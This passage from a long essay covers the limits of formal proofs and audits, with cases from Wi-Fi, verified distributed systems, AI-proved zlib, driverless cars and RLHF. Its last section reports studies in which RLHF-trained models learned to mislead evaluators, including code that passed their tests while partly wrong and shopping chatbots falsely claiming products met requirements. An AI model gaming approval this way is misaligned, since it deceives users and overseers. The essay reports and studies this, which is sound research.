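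Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested two repairs. A device must not reset the counter of a key already in use, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with these repairs, the keys stay secret and each side is really talking to the other. Without the repairs, the model has the 2017 weakness. The proof has about 70 intermediate results, which a computer can check in about two hours. Producing it took about a year of one person's time, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

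They already knew what the earlier proof had missed, so their success is weak evidence that modellers can find such gaps unprompted. It is better evidence that a formal model is useful once somebody has found a gap. Informal reasoning about the repairs had already failed, but the model checked them against every sequence of events it could represent, including many that nobody had thought of.

The new proof also has limits, which Cremers and colleagues list. For example, they assume that one connection never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake at the same time. They exclude side channels (clues such as how long a calculation takes), the rest of the Wi-Fi standard and mistakes by manufacturers. Some Wi-Fi chips had such a mistake, known as Kr00k, and kept sending data after a device had disconnected.

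*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* examines whether vulnerable devices violate the security properties in the standard or those properties are insufficient. The properties proved in 2005 were insufficient, since they held throughout the attack. A similar gap has since appeared in work on WPA3, the successor to WPA2. According to *What a Mesh* (2026), formal verification has focused mainly on the messages between devices. The paper's own models also include the state machine inside each device, where the loops missing from the 2005 proof would be.

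### Sixteen faults around three proofs

The Wi-Fi case is a single failure, so it doesn't show where faults usually lie. Fonseca and colleagues looked for a pattern in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of data on several computers so that a service can survive a crash. They are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and any computer can fail. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, with machine-checked proofs of their protocols.

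The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the code and looking specifically for faults in the protocols. They found none in the protocols but 16 elsewhere. Most were in what they call the shim layer, the thin code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The last column shows how many of the faults their test kit could detect.

| Location | Faults | Example | Detected by the kit |
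|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | None | None |
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces | 10 |
| Specification | 2 | A check that can never fail | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approves any program if the prover crashes | 2 |

Chapar's fault with duplicated packets violated causal consistency, which roughly means that anyone who can see the effect of a change must also be able to see the change. Suppose one user stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivers the packet containing "NA" a second time. The server checks only whether it has received every update that should come before that one. It has, so it writes "NA" over "Request", and a third user sees a reply to a request that no longer seems to exist.

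The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's shim sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds as long as the communication properties in their model hold. They were right, so the fault was a wrong stated assumption, not an omission. Someone could have found it by comparing that assumption with the few lines of code that chose UDP.

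Verdi's fault with partial reads arose with TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes reliably and in order. The operating system may give a program only the first part of a request and supply the rest later. The shim was written to receive each request whole, so it tried to decode an incomplete one and crashed the server. The repair is to save the pieces until the request is complete. The proved code handles only complete requests, so partial ones do not appear in the proof.

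IronFleet's specification had a different kind of gap. Users normally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap and didn't regard the feature as part of what they had promised. They added a comment to the code saying so, which lets users take the limit into account.

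One of the shim-layer faults also involved proved code. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would try to list the entries it had missed, run out of a kind of memory called the stack, and crash. The proved function that made the list had correct logic, but the proof had no variable for stack memory, which every function uses, even those that don't deal with the network or the disk.

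### Testing only the edge

Fonseca and colleagues turned their findings into a test kit called PK, which does not test the proved code itself. Small test programs connect directly to the shim layer while the kit duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors. The kit also checks whether the verifier rejects programs that ought to fail. To test a specification, it disables random parts of a program and checks whether the damaged version still passes, as the altered IronFleet did.

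PK detected 13 of the 16 faults, and the three it missed included the one involving stack memory. This result favors the kit, because the researchers designed it after finding the faults, and they don't report how many new ones it would catch in another system. Even so, thoroughly testing the shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools was practical, because each was at most a few hundred lines long, in a trusted base that also included whole operating systems.

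The clustering partly reflects where the researchers looked. They studied only three systems and excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. But they did search the protocols and found no faults there, so the contrast with the 11 faults in the shim layers is informative. IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no shim-layer faults.

For comparison, they sampled 555 reports of known faults from four unproved systems in everyday use. Twelve of the faults were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, because these systems were larger and did much more than the prototypes. But the protocol faults show that experienced programmers make mistakes in this kind of protocol, and the proofs probably prevented some in the prototypes.

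### AI-written proofs for zlib

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the compression library zlib from C to Lean with little human guidance. As de Moura reports, the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved a theorem that amounts to

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level. The size limit was a by-product of the way Claude constructed the proof. In a version of the theorem that Lean published in June, the user sets a maximum output size instead.

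In a talk that March, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) described the code as proved "For every possible input". Even without the size limit, the equation covers less than this suggests, because it applies only to data that the program has just compressed. A decompressor also has to handle damaged files and files that an attacker has built to cause trouble. The equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. The existing tests rule that out, and Claude proved other theorems about parts of the compression format.

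In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (writing as kirancodes) tested the verified program by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He removed the theorems and documentation, then gave the job to another Claude agent, so that it wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

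They found two bugs. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no proof covered. An archive records how much data it contains, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A tiny file with an enormous recorded size could therefore crash the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and handles such files safely.

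The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. When a program requested a memory block of nearly the maximum size, an addition overflowed and produced a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little space, and the program could write past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026. Gopinathan reported it to the developers, who had a fix pending when he wrote. Proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime is correct, so none of the theorems about zlib could have revealed the bug.

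The fuzzers found no memory errors in the application code, although such errors have been a problem in C versions of zlib for decades. Much of this result is due to Lean, which prevents many memory errors even in code without theorems. The test is weaker evidence that the decompressor always gives the right answer, because these fuzzers mainly detected crashes and misuse of memory. The result still fits the earlier pattern. Fonseca and colleagues describe a study of 11 compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, that found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in the verified compiler CompCert. Gopinathan reports that there were bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

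Faults in the proof checker, such as the Lean kernel bug of August 2026, are a separate problem because they could cause it to accept a false theorem. The theorems proved about zlib were true but did not cover the faulty code.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

Cryptographic libraries are among the most common targets of formal proof, since a small mistake can expose many people's messages. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two such libraries from the company Cryspen, which he calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

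*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, quotes Cryspen's reply, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi's nine cases are compatible with this, but the others are harder to reconcile with it. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which are false statements that a proof takes as given. The two sides disagree partly about what "verified code" includes. Cryspen's narrower claim could mislead customers even if it is accurate, because someone choosing a library cares whether the whole library is safe.

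The proofs about the libraries also depend on a translation. The libraries are written in the programming language Rust, and a tool called hax translates the code into F*, the language used for the proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies several ways in which the translated program can differ from the original. If it does, the theorem is about a program that nobody runs. Reading the proof can't reveal such a difference, but comparing how the two versions behave might.

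Kobeissi's firm is in open conflict with Cryspen, which accused it of acting in bad faith, so the tone of both sides' posts deserves some caution. Cryspen acknowledges that verification has limits in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which says that HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of generated code, has had several bugs in nine years of use.

### How much a written boundary helps

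De Moura argues that proofs can expose assumptions that tests miss, because a programmer may build the same wrong assumption into a program and its tests. *We have proof automation now* gives the example of a program that reads the first byte of a block. The program assumes that the block isn't empty, and Lean can require a proof of that. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that AI agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot while proving more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs.

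But a proof exposes only the assumptions it uses, as with the water heater's unlisted heat sources. The 2005 handshake proof didn't need an assumption about the counter, because a device can reset its counter without revealing the key. Someone had to ask for a theorem about encrypted traffic before a proof could expose the fault. An AI that proves whatever theorem it's given won't solve this problem, but it could help by proposing other theorems for people to consider.

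The stronger argument for proofs is that they leave less to inspect. A verified program comes with a list of theorems, so a tester can see that the archive reader has none and start there. Choosing a starting point in 50,000 lines of ordinary code is much harder. But someone who hears that a library is "formally verified" and doesn't read the list may assume the proofs cover the whole library, which is the kind of overconfidence that worries critics of model audits.

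Even a careful reader may know which components a proof relies on without knowing what it assumes they do. The network is an obvious part of a distributed system's trusted base, but a reader who knows this may still not think to check for duplicated packets. The fuzzers in PK could check because operating system documentation already listed the ways a network is allowed to misbehave.

### Models without a clear edge

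Programs also suit this kind of testing because people wrote everything inside them, and because they interact with the outside mainly through calls that a tester can list and interfere with. A tester can restart and rerun a program a hundred million times if necessary.

A water heater also has a fairly clear boundary: its casing, cable and pipes. A tester who varied the voltage, room temperature and flow of cold water would soon discover a forgotten source of heat, but not *Legionella*, which can enter through the cold pipe in water with a normal temperature and flow.

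In models of people, faults are much less confined to the boundary with other software. The treatment missing from the pneumonia model was central to what the model was meant to describe. In the cost algorithm, access to care affected nearly every record. Testing the connections between those models and other software would have found neither problem. Nobody wrote the rules by which patients seek help or doctors respond, so any part of a model of their behavior can be wrong or incomplete.

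An economy is even harder to test, because nobody can restart it after an experiment and people may change their behaviour when a policy changes. Economists can test parts of a model against past data or in limited trials, but they can't use a fuzzer to test how households and the labour market interact, or try every combination of events.

Engineers can sometimes give a system a clear boundary by restricting what it can do. This is one reason proposals to verify an AI's actions against a world model look more practical for software than for society. A bank could prove that its payment program never pays the same bill twice, then test the few places where the program interacts with the network and the disk. To prove that its lending rules would never contribute to a recession, the bank would have to model borrowers, employers and other banks, and no one could say which parts to test first.

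## Driverless cars and omissions found on the road

Nobody wrote the rules for how pedestrians behave either, so a driverless car has to rely on a model of their behaviour. Its software detects nearby objects, classifies each as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, predicts where it will go and plans a path around it. Engineers write some of this model as explicit rules and train the rest on data. The software makes many decisions on every trip, often in front of witnesses and cameras, so driving is about the best setting there is for decision audits.

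### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A car that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

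The software predicted an object's path from its recent movements and a goal that depended on the object's type. It usually assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could use only their movements to predict that they would cross, and it discarded an object's recorded movements every time the classification changed. The NTSB's timeline shows how often the classification changed.

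| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
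| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software always predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's way. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, and by a rough calculation it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's normal braking limits. The software recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds, but another rule then delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to react in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

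The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A design review could probably have found this omission. The rules gave pedestrians a goal near crossings, so a reviewer could have asked what happened elsewhere. Before the crash, the strip between the carriageways also had a brick feature that looked like a path, and four signs telling people not to cross there. A traffic engineer might well have guessed from these that people did cross. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit lacked both ways of assessing risk and staff with a background in safety management, so perhaps nobody was responsible for checking for such omissions.

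Uber's driving record gave no such warning. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Anyone judging the software by these results would have worried about rear-end collisions. A decision audit that compared recorded predictions with where people went might have done better, since it wouldn't have required a crash.

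Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told investigators the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

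After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise adds that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

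In effect, the software had no way to represent a person whom the car had just hit and its sensors had lost. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software tracked the woman until the other car hit her, then lost her, detected her intermittently and finally braked for an unidentified obstacle. A camera on the taxi's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, also points out that the taxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

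A run-time check limited the harm. One wheel was spinning because the woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a halt. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The check needed no information about people, so it worked even though nobody had planned for someone under the car. But the manoeuvre it interrupted was a safety fallback, meant to get a car out of traffic after a crash. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote staff before moving again. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then.

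People at Cruise described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was strange, a paramedic would not have been surprised that someone hit by a car ended up underneath it, and could have asked what the software would do next. Versions with this collision subsystem dated from October 2021, two years before the crash.

An auditor can use the effects of a decision only if someone reports them. Cruise's remote contractors saw the dragging almost at once, yet the company first labelled the collision minor. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators the next day, but the company's written report to the federal road safety regulator that day left it out. A law firm hired by Cruise found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. California suspended the company's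 driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing while children get on or off. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between an older feature and a software release in August. The older feature kept the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and each part has a sensible purpose, so someone who reviewed them separately could easily have approved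 both.

This case is good evidence for decision audits. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had been corrected by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The law defines the offence clearly, and the buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing cars (Education Week, 2026). Most illegal passes also hurt nobody, so investigators could learn from many of them before any child was injured.

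The violations continued. Austin's school district had counted 19 by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of these came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. Ekbatani's (2026) *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the count at 24 by 20 January.

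At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, in Austin on 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November correction could not have prevented this violation, because the remote worker, whose job was to catch the software's errors, gave the wrong answer.

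In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had counted came after the correction. The original fault lasted only about two months and the period since has lasted almost a year, so this could be true even if incidents had become much less frequent. Waymo says that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Still, the incidents after the correction show that something was going wrong, and the regulator now has to find out what it was.

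### Hundreds of cars asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

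Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator more detail. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

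An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible rule can lead to this. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 2,400 an hour. At 2,000 requests an hour, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 3,000 an hour, 600 requests are still waiting after the first hour, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each request is as reasonable as it was before, but the harm depends on how many other cars are asking. A reviewer who looks at requests one at a time cannot see that, and could approve every one of them and still miss the traffic jam.

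One event defeated a precaution everywhere at once, as in the common-cause failures in reactors. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some stranded robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge of requests had also slowed its answers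 to the hotline. The city cautions that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's picture of its own operation omitted the number of simultaneous requests, which was safe to ignore while the fleet was small.

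A model audit could have found this problem by multiplying the number of cars by the requests each would send in a blackout, then comparing the result with the number of people available to answer. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers in another emergency spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response. Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send requests less often.

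### How many miles without harm

A person who waits for effects also needs to know how long to wait. Suppose that each mile carries the same small chance p of a certain harm, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without that harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

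e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without an event to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million miles. That rate is a natural target for deaths, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. If one event happens, the company needs about 474 million miles.

The last column of the table uses a rate of two million miles a week, the figure that NHTSA, the federal regulator, gave for Waymo in October 2025.

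| Rate to rule out | Miles needed without an event | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| One per million miles | 3 million | 1.5 weeks |
| One per 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| One per 100 million miles | 300 million | 2.9 years |
| One per billion miles | 3 billion | 29 years |

By the same rule, Uber's 50,000 trips on the Tempe route without a death could only show that the chance of a death per trip was below about one in 17,000.

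The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the release that caused the school bus fault came in August, so none of those miles could have tested that release. If the count restarts at every release, a company that updates its software often might never reach 300 million miles on one version. Carrying over miles from earlier versions assumes that the changes don't matter.

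The miles also have to be independent. On the evening of the blackout, 829 cars met the same conditions, which is closer to one trial than to 829. Adding cars to San Francisco would have made the backlog worse, but it would not have made a blackout of that size happen sooner.

### Near misses, simulation and larger fleets

Near misses exposed the school bus fault before it hurt anyone, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much harm to expect. None of the 12 passes that led to citations ended in a collision. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula shows that, on this evidence alone, up to 22 per cent of illegal passes might end in a collision. The true figure is surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from a model based on general knowledge of traffic and the cars' sensors.

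Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event once they know what to simulate. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulation was useful because the investigators already knew that someone might cross there. Tests in a simulator without jaywalkers would not have revealed that Uber's software handled them badly.

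Even for a known fault, simulation may give only a rough rate. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to estimate how often its collision fault could recur with a risk of serious injury. It estimated once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would have such an event every 5 to 50 weeks. Larger fleets therefore find rare faults sooner, although many of those discoveries involve an injury. Larger fleets also create faults that a small fleet doesn't have. According to reports listed by Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars. SFMTA wants emergency planning requirements to grow with the number of cars, because the risk of many failing together also grows.

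Omissions have to be weighed against what the cars do well. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. The comparison is the company's own, but such crashes, unlike deaths, are common enough among human drivers for a large fleet's record to be informative. If the figure is about right, a car with an incomplete model of the road can still be much safer than a human driver. But the comparison counts only injury crashes. It leaves out illegal passes that hit nobody and harm to patients waiting for delayed ambulances, just as the hospital algorithm's cost figures left out illness.

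### Looking for unknown hazards before release

The car industry's standard for this problem, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. Engineers call these functional insufficiencies. Koopman applies the term to the Cruise crash because the company's technical investigators found no hardware or software failure.

The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. To find unknown hazards, analysts examine the limits of each sensor and algorithm and ask what conditions might trigger those limits. Testers also drive long distances, vary simulations at random and keep monitoring the cars after release. Before release, the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This search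 goes well beyond a model audit, since much of it takes place on real roads.

It is unclear how well these methods find omissions. A fair test would compare the hazards a company found before release with those that appeared afterwards, but companies seldom publish the hazards they found before release. The Uber crash happened before the standard existed, in a unit that did little risk assessment of any kind. The law firm's report on the Cruise crash, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulator, leaves the assessment of the company's safety processes to engineering experts, and Koopman notes that the accompanying technical report also excludes those processes. Waymo's recall report explains the school bus fault but not what analysis preceded the August release. These accounts therefore can't show whether a careful search would have missed the same hazards. They also don't cover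 hazards that were removed after earlier searches found them.

Testers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind of hazard. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds of hazard seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in a million miles of testing, the chance of meeting a new kind on the next mile is about 12 in a million, or one new kind every 83,000 miles. This is a rare case in which something like completeness uncertainty can be estimated from data. The estimate applies to the roads and software used in testing, so it is less reliable for a new city or a new software release. It also depends on testers recognising a hazard when they see one. Before the blackout, a tester who saw a car wait 20 seconds for an answer at a dark traffic light would probably have recorded that the precaution worked, rather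 than a hazard.

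## AI advice judged before and after its effects are known

People who rate a chatbot's advice usually do so before seeing its effects, unlike a tester who can watch what a driverless car does next. For example, someone might ask which television to buy and give the answer a thumbs-up a week before the television arrives. The rating is a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, so it misses anything about televisions that the person doesn't know or consider.

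AI companies train models on these ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If raters can't foresee an effect, training on their ratings doesn't account for it. Raters' forecasts also depend partly on the answer, so a model can get a better rating by making the future look better than it will be.

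### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can differ from correctness. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and they already knew which outputs were correct. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage and the model's argument, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

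Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. The evaluators' error rate also rose, from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent (worse than chance) on one version of the question task and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on the programs.

The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and Wen and colleagues imitated the human checks by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators devised. The evaluators ran the code, so they saw some of its real effects, but only on the inputs they thought to try.

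A technique for looking inside models did no better than chance at detecting these errors, though it had been almost perfect at detecting a deliberately planted fault in another model.

### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found the same gap in a newer model, Llama-3-8B. They also tested a remedy they call hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it.

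The chatbots advised customers on products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot has a full description of each product, but the customer has to ask for details. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when a $1,000 television would have met the requirement scores 0.8.

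During training, a larger language model simulated the customers and raters. In one version, it compared two conversations as soon as the customer had decided. In the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution. The table gives the results for shopping advice from Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

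| How the rater judged during training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers chose something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

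Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Straight after deciding, the two groups were about equally satisfied, rating their chatbots 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5 respectively, so these ratings did not show which chatbot gave better advice. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings but stayed almost the same, at 3.71, for the other. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings also had a lower average benefit (−0.16, compared with 0.43) and a higher regret rate (64 per cent, compared with 23 per cent).

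The experiment is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know how it turned out, but much weaker evidence that they would discover an omission, because the researchers had already decided which effect mattered and told buyers about it. People who didn't buy a television got no further information, so if the chatbot had wrongly told a customer that none was suitable, the customer would never have found out. The researchers also gave participants their shopping requirements and wrote the chatbot's replies in advance.

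Both papers used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, whose developers also train them on tasks with checkable answers. The experiments show that training on immediate approval can produce this failure, but they do not measure how common it is in current models.

### A simulator with gaps of its own

In hindsight simulation, a world model generates the simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that this model needn't be very accurate. It isn't given the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcomes by exaggerating. The last row of the table supports their argument, since training with a weaker world model still produced a chatbot whose advice did more good than harm.

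However, that simulator was only less accurate about outcomes it could represent. It wasn't missing a whole kind of effect. To see the difference, suppose that the true benefit of a piece of advice a is

U(a) = S(a) + M(a)

where S(a) is the part that the simulator shows and M(a) is the part it omits. A rater who compares advice a with advice b sees only S(a) − S(b). If the omitted part is the same for both, it cancels out and the rater still picks the better advice. The rater goes wrong when M differs between them by enough to outweigh the difference in S.

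Suppose a chatbot advises people on their water heaters. In this example, which uses invented numbers, turning the thermostat down from 60 to 49 °C saves $40 a year but raises the yearly chance of a serious *Legionella* infection by one in 10,000. If we value the harm of an infection at $1 million, the added risk costs an average of $100 a year, so the higher setting is better by $60. In a simulator that omits bacteria, the lower setting would look better by $40, and training would teach the chatbot to recommend 49 °C to everyone. The chatbot wouldn't need to mislead anybody, because its raters would have seen the smaller bill and the warm showers for themselves. They might well feel more confident than raters who hadn't seen the advice's effects and knew they were guessing.

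Effects can also arrive after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Suppose that the benefit in any one period can vary by at most D, and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If raters see the first n periods, the rest can change the comparison between two ways of advising by at most

γⁿ × D / (1 − γ)

With no hindsight, n is 0 and the limit is D / (1 − γ). For yearly periods and γ = 0.95, the limit falls to 60 per cent of that value if raters see ten years of consequences, and to 8 per cent if they see 50. The proof assumes that raters see everything that matters in the periods they are shown, so it covers an infection that occurs after the simulation ends but not one that the simulation cannot represent.

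Hindsight training may help indirectly by making a chatbot more honest about subjects outside the simulation. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping, then gave it general tests of whether it made things up. Hindsight training raised its average score on one set of tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. A more truthful chatbot gives users a better chance of spotting a problem that the simulator left out, but the improvement is modest, and even an honest chatbot can't warn users about something it doesn't know.

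### Examples withheld from a risk report

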